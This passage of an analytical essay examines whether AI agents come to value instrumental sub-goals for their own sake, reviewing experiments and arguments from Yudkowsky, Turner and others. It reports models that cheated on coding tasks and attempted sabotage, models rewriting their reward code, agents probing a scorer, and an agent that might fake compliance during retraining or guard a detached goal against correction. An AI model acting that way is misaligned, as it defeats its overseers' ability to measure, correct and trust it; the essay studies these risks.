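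Many experiments with language-model agents test whether they pursue useful means. An agent that acquires money or computing power because its task requires them is pursuing a tied sub-goal. This behaviour is not evidence that it would continue after the task ended. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, gives agents tasks with several goals to see how they handle the instrumental ones. It first tests their basic abilities, because an agent that keeps failing may have the right goal but pursue it badly.

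Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stop pursuing a means once it has served its purpose. They were looking for early signs of what some AI researchers call "intrinsification", in which a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. Four models managed a fund in a simulated stock market, with the goal of reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The researchers told them to maximize profit first, as a temporary step towards that goal, and to switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size.

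The temporary phase lasted for up to 64 rounds of trading, and ended at a set round whatever the agent did. The agent had to check the size of the fund to find out that it was over. Arike and colleagues then watched ten more rounds and scored two kinds of failure:

- **Wrong purchases.** If an agent with no temporary goal spent 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks, and an agent coming out of the profit phase spent 60%, the score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.
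- **Failure to sell.** This score was the share of the fund still in high-emission stocks at the end, minus the share for an agent with no temporary goal. The instructions had told the agents to sell these stocks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made the wrong purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, though it was slightly slow to sell in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini made substantial errors after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought nearly the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones as the profit phase got longer. The agents were generally better at starting correct actions than at reversing earlier ones.

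A longer profit phase made every model worse at switching goals, which might suggest that the means was becoming an end. To find out why, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the failures shrank greatly, so the agents had not simply lost track of instructions given long before. Next they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own past actions with nonsense. The agents did worse as the amount of nonsense increased, and the models that had been worst at switching goals tended to be worst here too, although most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

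The agents were most likely repeating what they had been doing, as a person might drive to the old office out of habit on the first day of a new job. An agent can copy nonsense from its own history without being attached to it, so continuing to buy profitable stocks doesn't show that an agent is attached to profit.

In a harder version of the test, the agents also received messages pressing them to pursue profit. When Arike and colleagues asked them at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini's answer matched the temporary goal in a large majority of runs, while Sonnet's never did. GPT-4o mini may have lost track of its original goal as well as repeating old actions, though its answer could also have continued the pattern of those actions.

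Whatever the cause, the goal came from an instruction, not training, so a new conversation would have removed it. All four models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Arike and colleagues say the test was too easy for Sonnet and advise against using it to compare future models.

### Habits learned for a training score

A closer parallel to Ruth would be a model that learned a behavior in training because the behavior raised its score, and that still does it when nothing is being scored.

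In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. This is doubtful evidence of a means becoming an end, because what spread was misconduct in general, and the models did not seem to seek high scores in other settings. The misconduct also spread much less when the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, even though the models still cheated. If cheating had become appealing simply by being paired with reward, those instructions should have made little difference.

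The models may instead have learned what kind of character they were. Schulz and Scheuber point out that rewards can strengthen a persona, a character the model learned from its training text. They cite a reasoning model that researchers had rewarded for giving incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, it named characters such as DAN more often than before. DAN comes from people's attempts to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. A model that has adopted such a character may behave badly in many settings without valuing anything it once did for reward.

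Schulz and Scheuber also describe a study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks where the models could get the reward without doing the task. In a small but measurable fraction of trials, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. This shows that they carried a learned approach over to a new situation. However, rewriting that code is also a way to get reward, so the models may still have been pursuing reward, only more directly.

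In July 2026, an incident occurred during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents involved seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in understanding how the scorer worked. It is unclear from this whether their interest was tied to the score, because an agent could want to learn how the scoring works either to get a high score or because it has come to find scorers interesting in themselves.

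### The test that would settle it

A devaluation test could separate these possibilities. Suppose that a language-model agent plays text-based games in which it collects tokens and exchanges them for points, and that the points are its training score. After long training, the experimenters change the rules so that tokens no longer buy anything. They tell the agent this and check that it has understood, just as experimenters check that a rat now refuses the food. The test then needs two stages:

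| | Tied | Lagging | Detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games without any score | Stops collecting tokens | Keeps collecting | Keeps collecting |
| Long further training, in which collecting tokens wastes time and lowers the score | Does not start again | Gradually stops | Keeps collecting |

The second stage should last about as long as the original training, and the agent should sometimes try going without tokens. Otherwise it might never learn that it scores better without them.

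The agent should also have to do something new to get the tokens, as Parkinson's rats did, so that habit alone could not explain its behaviour. Psychologists disagree about what a habit consists of. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that habits result from stored values in many models, but from repetition alone in more recent accounts. The stock-market experiment suggests that repetition matters a good deal in language models.

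A further control is necessary because language models' pretraining data includes stories about misers. Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing the trained model with a "told copy", the same model without the experimental training but given a description of it. If the told copy also hoards useless tokens, the trained model's hoarding may reflect only what it learned from such stories.

One proposed devaluation test is intended for studying compulsive behaviour. One copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make the outcome worthless, either by telling the agents or by silently setting the reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. If only the heavily trained copy keeps responding, although it still knows which response earns which outcome, excess habit is the more likely explanation. If both copies keep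 responding and know little about which response earns which outcome, faulty planning is more likely. Where researchers can identify the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response, they could switch it off and see whether the agent starts taking the outcome's value into account. The test could rule out a sub-goal that is still tied to the outcome, but without a long stage with feedback it could not show that a sub-goal has become detached.

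Schulz and Scheuber trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times (0.5^16). So researchers seem to have the tools to isolate the effect of a particular history of reward on a language model, which they could never do with Ruth.

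*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a related test in which a model explores a maze, and after each choice the experimenters adjust its internal activity in a direction that may represent success or failure. They would later reverse the adjustments. If the signals work as rewards, the model should start seeking the tiles it had learned to avoid, and vice versa. If it kept its old preferences through a long reversal, those preferences might be sub-goals that have outlasted the rewards that produced them.

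Both tests are still proposals. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them, and found none that used a told copy. No published study appears to have put a language model through devaluation and then given it enough further experience to show whether a learned sub-goal fades.

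## Arguments from human motivation to machine design

Without an experiment of that kind, people who expect machines to turn means into ends have to argue partly from human behaviour. The argument has five steps:

1. People come to value for themselves things that they first sought as means.
2. They do so because storing the worth of a thing takes less effort than working it out again each time.
3. Artificial learners save effort in the same way.
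4. Artificial learners will therefore come to value some means for themselves.
5. Some of these acquired ends will make them rank goals wrongly by their designers' standard.

Herd, Read and colleagues argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018) that, in people, anything that predicts a rewarding outcome becomes rewarding itself. This ability, which the neuroscientist Read Montague called our "superpower", lets people learn that money is worth pursuing. It also lets them collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. Herd's group thinks nobody should want artificial agents to change their goals so unpredictably.

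### Storing worth instead of working it out

People usually drop a plan once they know it is pointless. For example, Yudkowsky writes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate when they know the chocolate is gone. He rarely sees people lose track of plans they made themselves, and thinks they get confused mainly when they discuss goals in the abstract.

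This is a good objection to the idea that people confuse means with ends all the time, but it is weaker for money or work. One piece of news can cancel the single purpose of a trip to the shop, but not the dozens of purposes money has. The argument needs only some means to outlast their purposes, but a designer would also want to know how often that happens, which the human evidence doesn't show.

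The claim about effort is easier to check, because the cost of prediction grows very quickly. Suppose an agent has ten options at every step. To look six steps ahead, it has to compare

10^6 = 1,000,000 sequences.

An agent that can reach ten states in one step, and has stored a value for each, can choose among them by comparing ten numbers. Yudkowsky similarly describes subgoals as "cached intermediate states" between decisions and final goals. He argues that with enough computing power, an agent could skip subgoals and judge each action directly by its predicted effect on the final goal.

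Saving effort doesn't fully explain why a sub-goal would outlast its original drive, though. A stored estimate of what money is worth produces only a lagging sub-goal, unless money becomes a reward in its own right. Rigoli suggests that this happens in people because it simplifies decisions, but a stored estimate simplifies them just as much. Making money a reward saves only the further effort of correcting the estimate, which is useful only if the estimate is rarely wrong.

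Some apparent attachments to means are also sensible policies. Yudkowsky's example is a person who always leaves for the airport half an hour early, even on days when it looks like a waste of time. Say that missing the flight would cost her ten hours. Leaving early pays if it saves the flight more often than

0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05,

or one trip in twenty. She can't list everything that might delay her, such as twisting an ankle in the terminal, so a fresh calculation each morning would probably make her miss more flights. Someone watching might conclude that she enjoys airports.

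### Would a machine need to economise?

Computers can compare far more possibilities than people can, so a machine may have less reason to store the worth of its sub-goals. But the number of possibilities grows faster than computing power does. In the ten-option example, a machine a thousand times as powerful can look only three steps further. Deep Blue, the chess computer, searched by brute force and still scored positions by counting pieces, although pieces matter only as a way to win. An agent also has to choose what to think about, and Herd and colleagues point out that it can't work out the full consequences of every line of thought before following it.

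So machines will also store the worth of their sub-goals. A stronger version of the objection is that a machine only has to recheck its important sub-goals often enough, without recomputing everything. Yudkowsky proposes simple rules for deciding when to look further ahead. For example, an AI might estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think for much longer about an action that affects a lot. That seems feasible for a system with explicit plans, and it would detect a sub-goal that has obviously turned destructive, though not one that wastes a little of everybody's time.

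Another objection, that machines have no bodies and so no hunger or loneliness for a sub-goal to outlast, is weaker than it seems. The update rule that gives money its learned value works the same way whether the reward is a meal or a number. Bodily drives do provide a check, however. Hunger returns several times a day whatever a person has come to value, so a miser who tried to live for money alone would soon feel the mistake. Most artificial agents receive no reward once training ends. A machine is therefore less likely than a person to want money or status for human reasons, but if it does acquire a misplaced goal, it has no recurring drive like hunger to interrupt it.

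In 2001 Yudkowsky had a different reason for thinking that the human case wouldn't carry over. When people asked him whether an AI might find curiosity more interesting than the goal it was meant to serve, as they often did, he answered that they were assuming an AI would have human psychology. Success strengthens a person's thoughts about whatever she was doing, he argued, but an AI would judge what is desirable by a separate process, and the "strength" of a thought "may not even make sense outside of neural networks". His answer may be right about the systems he had in mind, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and reinforcement learning makes them more likely to repeat actions that led to reward.

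The best objection is that designers can resume an agent's training. If an agent hoards something useless, they can switch its learning back on or go back to an earlier copy, and nobody can do either with a miser. A fault that would be permanent in a person can therefore be repaired in an agent, provided that somebody notices it. This may be difficult, because an agent that pursues a useful means too eagerly looks diligent. The new training also has to include situations in which the means is useless, as with the key-collecting agents. If the reward function rewards the means, more training will strengthen the fault. A capable agent that recognised the retraining might behave as its designers wanted until it was over.

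The last step, from acquiring new ends to ranking goals wrongly, is plausible but doesn't need the human analogy. An office assistant program that came to value tidy records for their own sake might serve its employer well for years, and would go wrong only when tidiness competed with something more important. An agent can also rank goals wrongly without any means having become an end, if its reward function didn't distinguish means from ends in the first place.

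### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet it produced people who want sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. If training an AI is like natural selection, an AI may likewise end up wanting something that merely accompanied success in training. On a companion page for the book, they add that a superintelligence's final goals seem hard to predict, although some of its instrumental goals do not.

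In this evolutionary account, nobody comes to value a means as an end. A miser first wanted food and then learned to want money, but our ancestors didn't learn to want sex as a way to spread their genes. Sex is a means to reproduction only in terms of natural selection, which has no goals. Evolution shaped the drives, much as the researchers in the grid experiment selected reward functions for their hungry agents. Individuals then learn with those drives throughout their lives.

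The two processes also differ greatly in how much information they receive. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on slow processes that shape faster ones, illustrates this with a business that makes millions or billions of decisions over the years, while its owner learns only whether it goes bankrupt. The owner can't tell whether the accountant, the location or bad luck was to blame. Selection likewise acts on the outcome of a whole life without identifying which decisions caused it. It is slow and wasteful, but it measures the outcome that matters. Learning within a lifetime is much faster because it uses signals such as taste and pain, which can mislead. Once a person is alive, evolution has no further part in her decisions, so it can't correct her when she buys a diet drink.

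AI training resembles lifetime learning in that it repeatedly adjusts one network in response to what that network did. It also resembles evolution, because it stops and the agent then acts without further training. How much the network can learn from each adjustment depends on the task. A program that predicts text gets feedback on every word, while an agent that works for hours on a coding problem may get one score at the end. Evolution also gives sparse feedback, so the comparison with it seems more apt for long tasks with a single score than for AI training in general.

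Another objection is that the sweetener and contraception examples treat modern people as agents that evolution trained in one world and then moved to another. But a woman who uses contraception grew up in a world that had it, and she learned what she wants there. She and her ancestors are different learners who started with similar drives. The closest AI equivalent would be training a new agent in a new environment with an old reward function, and designers can change the reward function. This objection weakens the evolution argument as a forecast of what a trained agent will do after release, but not the more modest point that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee an agent that wants that result.

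### Reward as a cause of values

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting agents for high reward is not enough to show that they will want reward, since selection for genetic fitness did not produce people who want genetic fitness. Turner was responding to many researchers' fear that a very capable agent trained by reward would come to want reward itself and seize control of whatever delivers it.

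His own account starts with training, where reward makes the thoughts and actions that led to it more likely. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is looking at rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens whatever in the robot recognises rubbish and picks it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened pressing buttons. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish, so if it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason not to press.

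On this view, the robot came to tidy without ever reasoning that tidying was a means to reward, though its trainer may think of tidying as the way to get the button pressed. It resembles a version of Allport's sailor who liked the sea from his first voyage. If Turner is right, an agent can come to pursue many things for their own sake without first pursuing them as means, and the example of human misers is a poor guide to how that happens.

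Those ends may still be the wrong ones. Turner notes that when an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin fits this description closely. His account therefore predicts that agents will value something that accompanied reward, which may or may not be what the designer wanted. He advises designers to stop searching for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and to ask what each reward will strengthen.

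In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to training methods that adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. He had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, which is now the usual case and may matter a good deal. A language model's training text includes discussion of rewards, tests and cheating, so the model can produce the thought "this will score well" before it receives any reward, and further training can strengthen that thought. The study by Denison and others, in which models rewrote their own reward code, is some evidence that this happens. Turner allows that agents may care about reward somewhat, as some people do, but expects it to be a weaker motive than their others.

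### Keeping every sub-goal tied

The most direct remedy for detached sub-goals is to build an agent that can't have them. In the design Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, a sub-goal is desirable only if the AI predicts that it will lead to the final goal.

In Yudkowsky's design, a step has value only if it leads to the final goal. This is stricter than passing value back along a chain. Suppose the bus usually gets Ruth to the pension office, and a visit to the office usually gets her money, but the office is shut when the Sunday bus arrives. An agent that passed value back one link at a time would value the office because of the money and the bus because of the office, so it would catch the bus on Sunday. In Yudkowsky's design, the Sunday bus has no value because it never leads to money.

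Yudkowsky also asks programmers to give an AI the reasons behind their subgoals. They may want a young AI to work on improving itself before it helps the people around it. Yudkowsky would have them write down their reason, which is that a more capable AI could help more people later, so that self-improvement loses its value if it stops serving that purpose. Making self-improvement a second final goal would be quicker, but it would leave out the information the AI needs to know when to stop.

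Habits can break the link even in a system like this. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks the AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One evening she asks at 7:13, and it answers "Six-thirteen" because it has got used to starting with a six. His remedy is to record which sub-goal each shortcut came from, so that the AI can cancel the shortcut when the sub-goal lapses. He expects many harmless slips like this to appear before a dangerous one does. That is reasonable for habits that fail in ordinary use, but less reassuring for a sub-goal that helps in every test its designers think of, as collecting keys did while keys were scarce.

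In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes something close to an artificial miser. An AI permanently completes its only goal, after which every action is equally worthless by its own standard. It might then stop or act at random. But if the information that the goal is complete hasn't reached every part of the system, some subgoals will still be marked as worth pursuing, and the AI could lock on to one of them.

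The weakness of Yudkowsky's design is that it assumes explicit links between goals, which programmers can read and updates can follow. A neural network has no such links. The design still gives a clear standard for how a sub-goal should behave, but nobody can code it directly into a large language model.

### Fixed goals and changing concepts

Herd and colleagues consider the drawbacks of keeping an agent's goals fixed, assuming it is possible. They call a real change in what an agent wants **motivation drift**. It happens when a person learns to like mushrooms or comes to want money for its own sake. The remedy is to fix the goals permanently and have the agent predict the whole path from action to final goal every time it makes a decision, so that no intermediate step can become a goal.

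One drawback is the amount of computation such an agent needs, which may put it at a severe disadvantage against rivals that use stored values. Another is that an agent's concepts change as it keeps learning, so a fixed goal can come to mean something new. Herd's group calls this **representation drift**. For example, someone who decides that cows are pets will start protecting cows, although her wish to protect pets hasn't changed.

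Even a simple goal can become unclear as an agent learns more about the world. Herd's group takes an example from a 2016 thesis by Pärnpuu, in which an agent is built to make as many diamonds as possible. Its designer defines diamond by how carbon atoms attach to one another. The agent then learns about quarks, stops describing the world in terms of atoms, and has to decide what the definition now refers to. Human happiness is much harder to define than diamond. An agent told to make people happy might start by being kind to them and later conclude that giving them heroin better fits its improved understanding of happiness.

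People also revise their picture of the world, sometimes drastically, but mostly keep the same values. The chapter's example, again from Pärnpuu, is a Christian who loses his faith but keeps helping the poor. At first he helped them because God commanded it and because he hoped for an afterlife. Those reasons no longer apply, and he now gives others, such as common decency. Herd's group argues that helping the poor had become rewarding in itself, as money does.

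Here a detached sub-goal does some good, since the man keeps helping the poor after he loses the belief that led him to do it. But the case has the same gap as Allport's. The man may have helped the poor partly out of sympathy all along, in which case losing his faith removed only one of his reasons. The same process would also preserve bad values equally well. A believer who learned from his church to despise some group of people might still despise them after he has given up the church.

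Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, has argued for deliberately building this kind of stability into artificial agents. As Herd's group understands his proposal, many concepts would each have some motivating force, and no single one would determine what the agent does. If an agent has 100 equally weighted motives and comes to badly misunderstand one, 99% of the weight is unaffected, whereas an agent with only one goal has no other motives to offset the same mistake.

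The arithmetic works only if the errors are independent. If most of the motives involve the concept of a person, and the agent revises its idea of what a person is, those motives will all change together. How the agent adds up the motives also matters, because one motive with no upper limit can outweigh 99 that are easy to satisfy.

Loosemore has also asked how an AI could be clever enough to defeat humanity and yet accept smiley faces as proof of human happiness. Herd's group answers that it could if people had written its goals by hand and its intelligence had no part in interpreting them. Such an agent might understand that its designers meant something else. Letting it use that understanding to interpret its goals would help it avoid the smiley-face mistake, but would also let the meaning of those goals change as it learns.

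Learned motives also create a risk that an agent may tamper with itself. Herd's group imagines a device that gives lasting ecstasy, has no side effects and switches off long enough for its owner to eat. Someone who adds up future pleasure should accept it, but someone who asks whether her present goals would be achieved should refuse, because she would stop caring about them. An agent with fixed goals that judges actions by their predicted results should refuse for the same reason. An agent with learned motives may accept, because it may have come to value new sources of pleasure in general after earlier ones turned out well.

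It might instead change what it perceives. An agent that values rabbits could decide that simulated rabbits are less trouble than real ones, because value that spreads by association will spread to a good enough imitation. This is how the two designs compare on the chapter's account:

| What could change | Fixed goals, full prediction each time | Learned motives, as in people |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | Ruled out | Expected |
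| What its goals mean to it | May change catastrophically | Much steadier |
| Its own motives, edited for easy reward | Less likely | A serious risk |
| Its picture of the world, edited so that its goals seem met | Less likely, if the goals exclude imitations | A serious risk |

Herd's group presents this as an unresolved dilemma and doesn't recommend either column. One compromise in the chapter is to let stored values guide the agent's thoughts but to require full prediction before it acts. That would save most of the computation, but the agent would fully check only the actions its stored values had led it to consider, so a want that dominated its thinking could still narrow its choices.

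### Goals that leave room for other goals

All these designs treat a means as harmless while it stays subordinate. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, think it may even be beneficial. They start with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she first has to get cocoa powder, and if the oven melted or an egg got smashed while she was getting it, that would be a serious problem. Getting cocoa comes with unstated limits, because she still needs everything else for the cake.

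The limits are broader in a restaurant, where a chef who wants only the restaurant's long-term success bakes the same cake for a customer. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting anything they might need. He puts the eggs back where the chefs working beside him will look for them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for nearly every dish, so he tries to keep them free for everybody, while a chef who cared only about his own cake would grab them.

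Wentworth and Lorell observe that this looks like **corrigibility**, which in AI research means that an agent doesn't resist correction or get in the way of people's efforts to direct it. They also suggest dropping the final goal altogether. Such an agent would have only subordinate goals, and would avoid interfering with what almost any goal requires.

Wentworth and Lorell's description of sub-goals tied to a larger goal seems right, and it helps explain why detached sub-goals do damage. The cook is careful with the eggs because she still wants the cake. If getting cocoa became an end in itself, she would have no reason to be careful and would take all the cocoa in the shop. Her limits come from the larger goal, so it isn't clear what would supply them once that goal is gone. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the resources everyone needs could take its place. That would protect money, space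 and energy, which serve many goals, but perhaps not a family's photographs, which serve hardly any. It also doesn't settle who gets a scarce resource, such as the last clean plate in a restaurant kitchen. They present the idea as a direction for research, and suggest training many copies of a system to share work on common tasks to see whether the copies become as considerate of each other's work as cooks in a restaurant.

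Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, expects design to achieve less. His argument uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which covers whatever must be the case for some end to be achieved. To cut wood, a saw must be made of something hard. Similarly, to finish a long task, an AI must keep running and have enough resources. Fourie concludes that any capable system will have some instrumental goals because they follow from its having a task at all. He therefore argues that developers should manage these goals, by limiting what the system can do and arranging the environment it works in, rather than expect to remove them like bugs.

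This advice is sensible for tied sub-goals, which follow from the task. A detached sub-goal no longer follows from the task, so it would be a mistake to call it a necessary feature, and a developer who could remove it should. Limits on action, however, work for both kinds. If a budgeting program can't cancel the grocery order, the household still gets its food, whether the program is saving for a purpose or for its own sake. The limits become harder to set as systems take on more varied work, because a list of permitted actions short enough to be safe may be too short to be useful.

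### Would reflection correct a detached sub-goal?

A sufficiently thoughtful agent might notice that it is pursuing something pointless and stop, as people do. For example, a man of sixty can look at his bank balance, remember why he started saving, and spend some of the money on a holiday.

Whether it works depends on what the agent judges the sub-goal by. Suppose the version of Ruth who gives banked money 4 points in its own right gives an evening with friends 3, and somebody offers her a pill that would remove her wish to save. She foresees that after taking it she would spend her evenings with friends and bank nothing. By her present values, that means giving up 4 points to get 3, so she refuses. Her reasoning is faultless, but it preserves the want that is causing the trouble. If she also wished she could stop saving, as some people do, that wish would count in favour of the pill and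 might be enough to make her take it.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wants to help people will avoid unhelpful changes to its goals, because it will expect them to produce unhelpful results. But by the same reasoning, an AI would protect a sub-goal that had become detached from its original purpose. He proposes that the AI treat what its programmers wrote as evidence of what they meant, so that even its final goals are open to correction. It could then discover that a means had become a final goal by mistake, and would have a reason to fix it. This depends on the AI caring about the programmers' reasons, and holding that concern more firmly than the mistaken goal.

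Some philosophers doubt that an agent has this reason to guard its goals. An agent is rational about means if it takes the steps its goals require. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the steps for any goal it has. This objection applies only to the claim that any rational agent would protect its goals simply because it is rational. An agent that cares about how the future turns out, as Ruth cares about her savings, can still have a reason to protect its goals.

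Hunger strikers show that reflection can lead people far from their original drives. They still feel hungry, but they decide that something else matters more, and some of them die for it. Judged by those drives, this is about the worst ranking a person could have, yet the strikers may not consider it a mistake even after careful thought. So there is no general reason to expect reflection to return an agent to whatever its motives started from. Reflection tends to bring an agent's conduct into line with what it believes it values most, which may itself be something it acquired later.

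A language-model agent has more to reflect on, because its top goal is unclear. The user's request is supposed to be the top goal, but training on long tasks also rewards the agent for asking what a request is for, since a person who asks for a faster program may need a cheaper one. These questions have no set stopping point. An agent could ask why it follows requests at all, and the answer lies in its network's weights, where neither the agent nor its developers can read it.

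One reason for optimism is that developers have put an enormous amount of training into making AI models follow instructions. Instruction-following might be about as deep-seated in a model as thirst is in a person, who can question whether she wants to feel thirsty but can't reason herself out of it. The comparison may overstate what training does, because training discourages drift only when an agent strays from its task and fails. Training therefore tends to make the tendency to stay on task just strong enough for the situations it covers, and a longer or stranger line of thought after release could overcome it. Developers could provoke such thoughts during training and discourage them, but the agent would then have to reason well about every goal except its own, and that exception may be difficult to maintain.

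Memory would let an agent's odd conclusions about its goals last beyond the task in which it reached them. An agent that keeps notes may realise that its goals compete for its time, and that its future self could drop some of them, and so decide to rank them and record the ranking. This could be useful if the agent first examines where each goal came from and what it was for. If it fixes the ranking before doing so, it will keep any sub-goals that have already become detached from their original purpose.
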